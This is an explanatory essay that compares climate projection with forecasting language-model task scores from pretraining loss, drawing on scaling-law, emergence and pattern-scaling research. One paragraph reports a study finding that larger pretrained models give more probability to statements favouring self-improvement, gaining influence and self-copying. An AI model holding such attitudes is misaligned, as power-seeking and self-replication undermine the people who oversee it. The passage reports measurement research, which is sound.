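Some local feedbacks change a region's temperature far more than they change the global mean. When ice melts, it exposes darker land or water, which absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Clark and colleagues kept sea ice fixed to simplify their experiment. They cite earlier work in which leaving out the feedback from ice and snow reduced high-latitude warming under doubled carbon dioxide by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2.

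### Rainfall per degree of warming

All these difficulties affect regional rainfall projections, but the global average is fairly well understood. Air can hold roughly 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, but global rainfall increases more slowly. The IPCC's *Chapter 8*, on the water cycle, gives a very likely range of 1 to 3% per degree.

When vapour condenses into rain, it releases heat, which the atmosphere must then lose, mostly by radiation. Warming increases this loss by only a few per cent per degree, so total rainfall can't increase as fast as the air's capacity for vapour. The temperature change alone increases rainfall by 2 to 3% per degree. The overall rate can be lower because greenhouse gases also trap heat in the air directly, which reduces how much heat from condensation the atmosphere can lose.

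The global energy balance limits the heaviest rain less than it limits average rainfall, because a storm draws on moisture already in the surrounding air. Globally, extreme daily rainfall is likely to intensify by about 7% per degree of warming, according to a PBS article on the IPCC's findings. The table applies these rates to a warming of 2 °C.

| Quantity | Change per 1 °C | Change at 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
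| Air's capacity for water vapour | about +7% | about +14% |
| Global mean rainfall | +1 to 3% | +2 to 6% |
| Extreme daily rainfall, globally | about +7% | about +14% |

The slower rise in total rainfall also affects the winds. Rainfall is roughly the amount of rising air multiplied by the vapour it carries. If vapour increases by 7% and rainfall by 2%, the amount of rising air must fall by about 5% (1.02/1.07 ≈ 0.95). The resulting weakening of the tropical overturning circulation is one of the few wind changes in which Shepherd reports strong confidence, because it follows from thermodynamics.

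None of these rates applies directly to a particular region. If local air holds 7% more vapour but 10% less air rises over the region, rainfall decreases by about 4% (1.07 × 0.90 = 0.963). If 10% more air rises, rainfall increases by about 18%. A modest difference in projected winds can therefore determine whether rainfall is projected to increase or decrease. In tropical regions, changes in circulation can cause large departures from the common rule of thumb that wet places get wetter and dry places get drier.

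The air's capacity for water vapour can also increase without the amount of vapour increasing. Isla Simpson and colleagues reported in 2024 that climate models simulate a rise in water vapour over the world's dry regions during the past four decades, but observations show no such rise on average. One explanation is that soils and plants in these regions supply less moisture in reality than in the models. If so, the models may underestimate how dry the air will become there.

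Still, scientists can project the direction of change in some places. According to PBS, annual rainfall should increase in many areas, particularly at higher latitudes. Dryness should increase most around the Mediterranean, in south-western South America and in western North America.

### Regional changes that follow global warming

Many regional changes are more predictable than rainfall. Sonia Seneviratne and colleagues showed in 2016 that many hot extremes on land rise almost linearly with global mean temperature. The relation is similar across emissions scenarios, so these extremes at 2 °C of warming depend little on whether the world reaches that level early or late.

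Regional temperatures can rise almost linearly with the global mean but at a faster rate. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* projects that the hottest days in some mid-latitude and semi-arid regions will warm 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the globe. At 2 °C of global warming, the hottest days in those regions would be 3 to 4 °C hotter. Land warms faster than the ocean, and dry soil adds to the heat because less of the Sun's energy goes into evaporation.

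Observed regional trends don't always follow this relation. Kai Kornhuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that extreme heat in several regions, including north-western Europe, had increased faster than models simulate. Such a mismatch doesn't by itself prove the models wrong, because the observed trend combines the forced change with one particular natural fluctuation, and records are often too short to separate the two. Shepherd gives the example of drought in the central United States, which became less severe in the second half of the twentieth century. Global warming should have made it more severe, but natural changes in tropical sea temperatures appear to have been the main cause of the trend. However, he also cites evidence that the models of the time simulated too narrow a range of past regional trends, so their range of projected futures may have been too narrow as well.

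### From local climate to economic damage

Harm depends on what people build and how they adapt as well as on the climate, so even a reliable projection of local climate would not be enough to project harm. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood in a valley doubles, and the value of the buildings there triples as a town grows. Expected damage then rises sixfold, or threefold if the town also builds defences that halve the loss in each flood. The climate model provides only the change in the chance of a flood.

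Economists often estimate these effects by comparing economic growth in past hot and cool years, or wet and dry ones, and applying the relation to a projected climate. The past data may include some adaptation, such as a farmer's response to one dry summer, but not adaptation to conditions people have never experienced.

A dispute over one such estimate shows how fragile the statistical step can be. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) projected in *Nature* that climate change would lower global income by 19% by mid-century, compared with a world without further warming, a loss of 38 trillion dollars a year. Most earlier studies had used national data, but Kotz's team divided each country into about 20 regions on average. They also allowed changes in the weather to affect growth for up to ten years.

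The first problem was an error in the data for Uzbekistan. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found anomalies in the country's figures for 1995 to 1999. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the original figures had been converted with the wrong kind of exchange rate, which produced a large artificial jump between 1999 and 2000. The study had projected a 62% loss of global output by 2100, about three times similar earlier estimates, Retraction Watch (2025) reports. Removing Uzbekistan alone brought the estimate close to those earlier ones.

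The second problem was that Kotz's team had treated the regions as independent, which made their estimates look more certain than they were. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found that the part of economic growth their statistical model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that the regions move exactly together.

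A standard formula for averages shows how much this matters. If *n* regions have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as this number of independent regions:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

For 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, this gives 20/13.35, or about 1.5. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the study's more complicated calculation, but it shows why 20 times as many rows of data may contain little more evidence.

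When Schötz allowed for the correlation, annual mean temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. In the original study, the losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049, but after his correction they remained indistinguishable until at least 2100. This method, applied to these data, can't separate the effect of climate from the many other causes of growth, so the result doesn't show that warming is harmless. Adding all the climate variables only raised the share of variation in growth that the model explained from 25.5% to 29.1%.

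In August 2025, Kotz's team published a revision that corrected the data for Uzbekistan and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. *PIK's Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised (2025)* puts the loss at 17% of global output, or 32 trillion dollars a year. The likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision hadn't resolved his objection, because regions can be correlated through a shared economy even when far apart. The team replied that the correlations weakened with distance. But in the original analysis, Schötz had found an average correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart, about the same as for closer regions. That supports his objection, although the revised model also controls for long-term economic trends, so the remaining correlations may be different.

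*Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction, and the team retracted the study on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that the team would submit a new version for peer review. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* notes that a network of central banks and financial supervisors had only just used the original estimate to update its climate scenarios.

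## Why are task scores harder to predict than pretraining loss?

Language model developers also find particular outcomes harder to predict than an average. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to use much smaller models to predict a large model's loss and one of its abilities. OpenAI accurately predicted the loss and most of a set of coding results, but on another task the smaller models' results did not predict the large model's well.

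### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

For the loss, OpenAI used a simpler scaling law than Hoffmann's, with compute as the only input:

*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results from that run. The actual final loss, measured on the company's own code, was very close to the prediction.

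OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to measure how well its models wrote short Python programs. It let each model try each problem many times, took the logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that worked), and averaged this over a group of problems. It predicted this average for GPT-4 rather than the number of problems the model would solve at the first attempt. Like the loss in Amodei's addition example, this average can show progress while a score based on one attempt stays near zero.

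OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely to give a reliable pass rate. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The smaller models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the other predictions were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

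Smaller models' results were misleading on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so an extrapolation would have given GPT-4 a low score, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on many school and professional exams, but published no advance predictions for them.

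### From a probability to a right answer

Multiple-choice scores might seem easy to predict, because they start from the model's loss on the correct option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation from that loss to the final score:

1. Take the loss on the correct option of one question.
2. Convert the loss into a probability, which is 2^−loss if the loss is in bits.
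3. Divide this probability by the total probability of all the listed options. The total is usually below 1, because the model also gives some probability to other text.
4. Count the answer as right if the correct option has a higher probability than every wrong one.

The table applies these steps to one question with four options. The probabilities are invented.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
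|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct option, in bits | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total for all four options | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Correct option's share of the total | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Answer | right | wrong | right |

The loss falls steadily as the model grows, but the medium model gets the question wrong because one wrong option has become more attractive.

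To find out how common such cases are, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and each quantity in the list. A correlation of 1 means the model with more compute always does better.

On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of difficult school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct option was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting the log-probability to a probability made no difference, since it leaves the models in the same order. But when that probability was divided by the total for all the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking the answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Ranking these measures by their correlation with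 compute gave a similar order for most benchmarks and model families.

The Brier score has no sharp threshold, but it was still hard to predict. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It therefore still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and it was slightly less predictable than the correct option's share of the probability.

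These fluctuations do not cancel over a large benchmark the way warm and cold regions do in the global mean, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain. Suppose that on each of 100 questions the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 and the strongest wrong option 0.35. It gets all of them right. If the wrong option's probability then rises to 0.45 on half the questions and falls to 0.25 on the other half, its average is still 0.35, but the score drops to 50%. The model now gets the first half wrong, and it gains nothing on the second half because it already had those questions right.

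A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. This may be possible, because wrong options also tend to become more probable as compute grows. But among cases where the correct option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether forecasters can extrapolate these probabilities accurately.

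### Tasks with many steps

Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, its chance of completing 20 steps is *p*^20.

| Success at each step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a task takes about 20 steps and all of them must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time almost never completes it, while a model at 99% usually does. Scores on single steps would show gradual improvement between the two. Harnesses matter so much for the same reason: if a tool for checking the work lets the model repair half its mistakes, success at each step rises from 90% to 95%, and success on the whole task roughly triples.

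These two ways of measuring are central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, which they called "emergent", are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and two co-authors argued that emergence may be a mirage, because the jumps often come from all-or-nothing scores and a more gradual measure of the same models shows steady progress.

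The compounding example supports their argument, but the jump still matters to a user. Someone who needs a finished tax return has little use for one with 18 of 20 steps correct. The gradual measure gives the user advance warning if a forecaster can use it to predict success on the whole task.

Converting the success rate for each step into a success rate for the whole task magnifies errors. If a forecaster expects 98% success at each of 20 steps and the true figure is 97%, the forecast for the whole task is 67% and the true result is 54%. Real steps also differ in difficulty, and one misunderstanding can spoil several of them, so the forecaster may not be able to get the task score by multiplying a single per-step rate by itself.

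### Different results from identical training

Task scores can jump even when the measure is gradual. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that some sudden jumps in ability are real, but that the model size at which they appear depends partly on chance. They trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the training data.

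In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained models of each size with 200 different random seeds. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, while others mostly failed.

Variation between training runs can make gradual progress look abrupt. If 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, the most common result switches from failure to success, although the chance of success has risen by only 20 points. Researchers who train one model of each size may, by chance, see a sudden jump, a steady rise or even a decline. Zhao and colleagues found all three patterns.

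They also checked whether the scoring method caused the clusters. For each sum, they replaced the right-or-wrong mark with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which varies continuously. The clusters remained. This measure is still strict, because one bad token determines the result, but it has no threshold that could create the gap between the clusters.

The experiment also distinguishes the smallest size at which a model can learn the task from the size at which most runs learn it. Researchers often confuse the two. No model with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A researcher with only one run of each size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be to learn the task.

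A second experiment used existing language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. To avoid training many models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues randomized the parameters in the last part of each model and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

| Model and share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, 5% | Near 0% for most runs |
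| 0.5 billion parameters, 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion parameters, over 20% | About 25% or more for all runs |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 10% | About 25% or more for all runs |

The models near 0% scored far below the 25% expected from guessing because they had not learned to answer with one of the listed options. The two clusters mainly reflect whether a model had learned this format. For the smaller model trained on 10% MMLU, the loss on the answers also formed two clusters. But the training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs.

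The average of Deser and colleagues' 40 climate runs approximates a forced change that all the runs share. But if half the runs of a language model score 90% on a task and half score 0%, the average of 45% describes none of them. A developer who can afford only one large run therefore needs to know the chance of success as well as the likely score if the run succeeds.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They studied Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned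 it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

The probability of the correct digit stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Several attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one, changed at the same time. One head began to focus on the previous token, and another on the token to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement.

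This result makes it hard to attribute every jump to how tasks are scored. It also suggests how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly, since many small jumps at different times can add up to a gradual decline. However, both research teams used small models or simple tasks. Larger models learned these tasks more reliably, so chance may matter mainly for abilities that are barely within a model's reach. This hasn't been tested on frontier models because nobody could afford to train one 200 times.

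### Predicting an average over tasks

One way to reduce the problem is to predict average error over many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They fitted a kind of loss-to-score curve that relates a model's perplexity to its average error over a set of tasks. They then used it to predict the average error of two larger training runs from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute.

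Their success doesn't contradict what Schaeffer and colleagues found about wrong options. Fluctuations on single questions can lower a score without making it erratic if they lower it by a similar amount in models of similar size. Averaging over tasks then removes much of what is peculiar to each task. Similarly, climate scientists can project global rainfall better than rainfall in one region.

The individual tasks were much less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho plotted performance on each of the 46 tasks in Gadre's data against the loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Among the other 28, performance got worse on some tasks, improved and then declined on some, and jumped suddenly on others. Some tasks had no visible trend, and others were too noisy to forecast reliably.

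Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of held-out text can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4, the collection of web text, with models trained on RedPajama, another public dataset. They used two tasks: HellaSwag, in which the model picks a sensible ending for a short description, and CoQA, in which it answers a series of questions about a passage.

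| Task | With loss measured on C4 | With loss measured on computer code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both training sets give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The task scores are the same in both columns, and only the loss they are plotted against changes. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 60% and both have a loss of 3 bits on web text. If the C4 model has seen little code, its loss on code might be 4 bits, compared with 2 for the RedPajama model. On a graph of score against loss on code, the C4 model's weakness at code alone would make it appear to use what it had learned better, because it reaches 60% at a much higher loss.

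Pretraining loss is less well defined than global mean temperature because developers have to choose which text to average the loss over, while climate scientists average temperature over the same planet whichever model they use.

### How much depends on the test

The 39% depends on how the experiments were set up. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with another team's on ten tasks that both had used, and three showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in Gadre's data, where the questions had fewer answer options, but followed a clean curve in the other team's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other team's results showed no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

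Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to "current practice" and think better measurement methods may solve some of these problems. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) already provide evidence for this. They trained 255 models, compared three formats for MMLU, and attributed much of the irregularity to the wording of the questions and how researchers score the answers.

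| Format | Variation explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| List the options and score only the letter of the answer | 28% | 82.0% |
| Score the text of each answer as a continuation of the question | 68% | 57.7% |
| List the options and score the letter together with the text | 61% | 81.3% |

The usual letters-only format gives the highest scores, but they are the least predictable. The combined format keeps nearly all of the accuracy and more than doubles the share of variation that scale explains. Using this format, Held and colleagues could predict loss from compute, and then accuracy from loss, even for other developers' models that they had not used to fit the curve. They also report reliable scaling on various other tasks.

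A forecaster can expect a regular curve from standard tests 39% of the time, and a careful tester can probably do better. But the best format still left about a third of the variation unexplained. Forecasters also can't always choose a convenient test. A hospital, for example, needs to know about the mistakes its staff will encounter.

### What an average can hide

Irregular results also occur in systems that have no prompts or multiple-choice options. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* examines networks that forecast 71 atmospheric quantities, such as the temperature or wind at a given height. Each forecast is scored by the size of its error, so no pass mark could cause a jump.

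The networks learn to predict the weather six hours ahead. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these predictions in a row, each using the previous one as input, so errors build up, as they do in a task with many steps. Compute and pooled error fit closely at six hours, but the fit worsens until about 190 to 200 hours, then improves. Extra compute also brings a smaller proportional benefit at long ranges.

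The pooled error hides larger differences between the variables. In forecasts more than about 180 hours ahead, north–south wind near the surface no longer follows a clear scaling law for the amount of training data, although most variables still do. The scaling law for compute also fails for some temperatures and for the heights of several pressure levels. These few failures have little effect on an average of 71 variables. A developer who looked only at the pooled error could wrongly assume that a larger network would improve every part of a ten-day forecast by a similar amount.

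Some of the differences inside an average are predictable. Held and colleagues introduced relative scaling laws to measure whether the gap between two kinds of text grows or shrinks with compute:

relative error = error on one kind of text ÷ error on a baseline = γ × *F*^Δβ

Here *F* is the compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the error on the first kind of text is higher and Δβ is negative, the gap shrinks.

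On MMLU, the gaps between subjects did shrink. For models trained on one of three datasets, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss on science and mathematics questions from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte, and on humanities questions from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and mathematics loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, or by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute.

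Held and colleagues also tested models on statements expressing attitudes that would be risky in an AI system. As compute grew, models gave more probability to answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves. The probability of answers in favour of scheming or resisting correction stayed about the same or fell. The test measures the probabilities a model gives to answers straight after pretraining, which may differ from how it behaves after post-training.

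Loss fell for texts from every country, but some gaps between varieties of English widened. Loss fell more slowly for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English than for American English, while Canadian English caught up slightly. In models trained on one dataset, Nigerian and Singaporean English began within a percentage point of each other. By the largest compute budget, Singaporean English was about 2% behind American English, and Nigerian English was about 5% behind.

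Across ten countries, the loss tended to improve faster where more English speakers were online when researchers collected the texts, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the training data. Training a larger model on the same amount of text changed the gaps between varieties in much the same way, whereas giving a model of fixed size more text improved the loss on every variety and left the gaps almost unchanged.

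## Do equal warming and equal loss give equal local results?

Forecasters can predict a regional climate or a task score in two steps. They first estimate the average (global warming or pretraining loss), which they do fairly well, and then use a rule to convert it into the local result. Such a rule can work only if two worlds with the same global warming have similar regional climates, or if two language models with the same pretraining loss get similar task scores. Even then, forecasters can use the wrong rule.

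### Scaling a pattern

For temperature, the simplest rule is pattern scaling, with a fixed coefficient for each place:

local change = coefficient × global warming + error

Santer, Wigley and colleagues (1990) introduced pattern scaling in *Developing Climate Scenarios from Equilibrium GCM Results*. (A GCM, or general circulation model, is a global climate model.) They had simulations of a climate fully adjusted to doubled carbon dioxide and wanted projections for the years before that point. Suppose such a simulation shows 4 °C of warming globally and 6 °C in one region. The region's coefficient is then 6/4, or 1.5. If a simple model puts global warming at 1 °C in a certain year, pattern scaling puts the region's warming at 1.5 °C.

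The method is popular because it takes little computation. A simple model of the Earth's energy balance can calculate global temperature for many scenarios, including ones never run through a full climate model, and a multiplication turns each result into a map.

*Assessment of Regional Climate Change and Effectiveness of Pattern Scaling Approaches* (Wallace, Osborn and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program ClimGen finds the coefficients. It smooths out the year-to-year fluctuations in a long climate simulation. Then, for each grid cell on land and each calendar month, it fits a straight line to the local temperature change against global warming. The slope is the coefficient, and the error term contains everything else, including internal variability and any real departure from a straight line.

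The IPCC's *Working Group I*, the scientific volume of its third assessment, states that the method assumes the pattern adequately captures the forced change and applies across a wide range of forcings. Mitchell (2003), in *Pattern scaling*, calls the linear relation to global temperature the critical assumption. According to Wallace and colleagues, his work and an earlier study found that the relation was not exactly linear, but the resulting errors were small compared with other uncertainties, such as the choice of climate model.

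Wallace and colleagues tested the method on HadGEM2-ES, a British climate model, in a scenario with very high emissions. At first, the typical error over land was about 30% of the typical local temperature change. It fell to about 15% as global warming approached 3 to 4 °C, and rose again to about 20% beyond 10 °C. The early error was large partly because the researchers compared the scaled pattern with a single run. That run's natural fluctuations counted as errors, and they were large relative to the small warming at that stage.

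Wallace and colleagues also compared patterns fitted to different scenarios. Up to about 3 °C of global warming, a pattern fitted only to low-emissions runs did nearly as well as the others. Beyond that it did worst, because it underestimated warming over many land areas. The pattern fitted to the high-emissions runs did best. They suggest that changes in vegetation and soil moisture may amplify the warming in ways that barely appear in a low-emissions run.

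Pattern scaling gives only the change in temperature, so a user has to add that change to a map of the present climate to get the temperature itself. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* used different maps, such as one based on observations and one from a climate model, and found that the choice can shift regional average temperatures for 2100 by up to 3 °C. That shift can turn a region from a relative winner into a relative loser in a formula for economic damage.

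### Why temperature coefficients average to one

Global warming is the average of local warming, weighted by area. This limits the coefficients. Let *w* be the share of the Earth's surface in each region, so that the shares add up to 1, and let *p* be the region's coefficient. Leaving out the errors, which must average to zero:

global warming = Σ *w* × local warming = Σ *w* × *p* × global warming

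Dividing both sides by global warming gives:

Σ *w* × *p* = 1

For example, *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* reports that land typically warms about 50% faster than the planet as a whole, so its average coefficient is about 1.5. Land covers about 29% of the surface and contributes 0.29 × 1.5 = 0.435 to the sum. The ocean must contribute the remaining 0.565, so its average coefficient is 0.565/0.71, or about 0.8.

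If the global average is right, a warming pattern can't be too warm or too cool everywhere. If it gives too little warming over land, it must give too much somewhere else.

Rainfall coefficients have an average too, but its value comes from physics and observation rather than arithmetic. Rainfall also can't fall below zero. If a region lost 30% of its present rainfall for each degree of warming, a linear formula would predict a 120% loss at 4 °C. ClimGen therefore uses a more complicated formula for rainfall than for temperature.

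The overall loss is a weighted average of the losses on different kinds of text, so those losses are constrained in the same way as regional temperatures. Suppose computer code makes up a fifth of the held-out tokens. If the overall loss falls by 0.10 and the loss on code falls by 0.30, code accounts for 0.06 of the overall fall. The loss on all other text must then fall by 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 on average.

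Task scores have no such constraint. If the loss falls by 0.10, scores could rise on every benchmark or on none, so a forecaster can't check one predicted score by adding up the others.

### Comparing at the same level

Climate scientists can also compare simulations directly at the same warming level, without using the straight line. Wallace and colleagues used high-emissions runs in which the model reached 2, 4 and 6 °C above the 1961–1990 average in about 2038, 2073 and 2108, and took a 30-year average around each of these years.

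This method and pattern scaling both assume that a region's climate depends on how warm the globe is, regardless of how it reached that temperature. Pattern scaling also assumes that the local change at 4 °C is twice the change at 2 °C. Using warming levels does not require that assumption, but it gives results only for levels that some simulation has reached.

All the simulations need the same baseline for warming. The world was about 0.35 °C warmer in 1961–1990 than in the late nineteenth century, so measuring from the earlier period would move each of those dates by about seven years. Comparing language models likewise requires measuring their losses on the same held-out text.

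Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared language models at equal loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). At regular points during training, they recorded each model's loss and its scores on 12 tests, which included exams, reading comprehension and math word problems.

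When Du and colleagues plotted score against loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve on each test. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly scored about the same if their losses were equal. The researchers then trained 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and found the same pattern. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models also followed a common trend, except early in the training of the largest one.

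On eight tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues checked whether right-or-wrong marking had caused the threshold on the two exams. The threshold remained when they used the probability of the correct option or the Brier score. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than this before they reached the threshold. Right-or-wrong marking therefore can't explain the threshold, though the wording of the questions may still contribute, as it did in Held's experiments with MMLU.

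### Converting a loss into a score

A straight line can't describe these scores for long, because they have a lower limit set by guessing and an upper limit of 100%. A common choice for the loss-to-score curve is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

score = *a* + (*b* − *a*)/(1 + *e*^(*k* × (*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *L* is the loss, *a* is the score from guessing, and *b* is the highest possible score. *L*₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between *a* and *b*, and *k* sets how steep the curve is there. The table uses the invented values *a* = 0.25, *b* = 1, *k* = 10, and *L*₀ = 2.0 nats.

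| Predicted loss | Predicted score | Rise in score if the true loss is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 25.5% | 0.11 points |
| 2.2 | 33.9% | 1.70 points |
| 2.0 | 62.5% | 3.74 points |
| 1.8 | 91.1% | 1.46 points |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 0.09 points |

At the midpoint of the curve, the slope is 0.75 × 10/4 = 1.875, so an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the score by about 3.75 points. On the flat parts, the same error makes almost no difference. With a linear temperature pattern, an error has the same effect at every level of global warming. For example, if a region's coefficient is 1.5, an error of 0.1 °C in global warming changes the local result by 0.15 °C.

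A loss prediction that looks excellent may therefore be too rough to predict a score. The two sets of constants for Chinchilla's scaling law give losses about 0.05 nats apart, and at the midpoint of this curve that gap would change the score by about 9 points.

The flat part of the curve also makes prediction difficult. A developer whose small models all have losses above 2.5 would see scores between 25% and 25.5%, and could hardly tell where the curve will start to rise or how steeply. Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from models with higher losses. Extrapolating a temperature pattern is safer. The low-emissions pattern in the HadGEM2-ES test had the general shape of the warming from the start, though it became gradually less accurate beyond 3 °C.

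### A new dataset shifts the curve

Du and colleagues kept the training text the same in their own experiments. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed it, along with the architecture, the tokenizer, the model size and several training settings. They used more than 6,000 saved versions of models, and measured task loss rather than scores. A formula similar to a scaling law fitted most of their results well:

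task loss = *K* × (*L* − *E*)^κ + *E*_task

*L* is the loss on general text. *E* is the lowest loss that a model trained on the given dataset can reach on that text, and *E*_task is the lowest it can reach on the task. *K* and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model size or training settings hardly affected the curve. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually had a small effect, but changing the training data shifted the curve substantially.

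The table shows four models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. C4 is the web text collection from earlier experiments, and FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages selected for educational value. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text very differently. The loss on general text is an average over five collections.

| Model and training data | Loss on general text | Average task loss | Task loss on MMLU | Task loss on HellaSwag |
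|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models have the same loss on general text, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the average task loss by only 0.16 on FineWeb-Edu and 0.03 on C4.

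The average covers five tasks, and MMLU accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap between the Llama models. On HellaSwag, the model trained on C4 is slightly better. New training data shifts the curves for different tasks by different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions, so a forecaster needs a separate correction for each task.

Lourie and colleagues call the regularity for fixed data the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and assume it in their experiments. That goes further than what Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured. On ARC-Challenge, one of their Mamba models followed the curve for task loss but never scored above chance. The evidence that equal loss gives equal scores comes from studies such as Du's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention a possible exception to their result, a model from earlier work that gained layers during training and had a different relation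 between perplexity and accuracy.

### The closest parallel

Temperature patterns have a similar weakness, in that they differ considerably between climate models, though they change little between emissions scenarios. In a large collection of climate models, Wallace and colleagues found that only about 10% of the local variance in annual temperature came from a model's pattern changing between scenarios. For annual rainfall, the share was about 20%, though internal variability probably inflates that figure.

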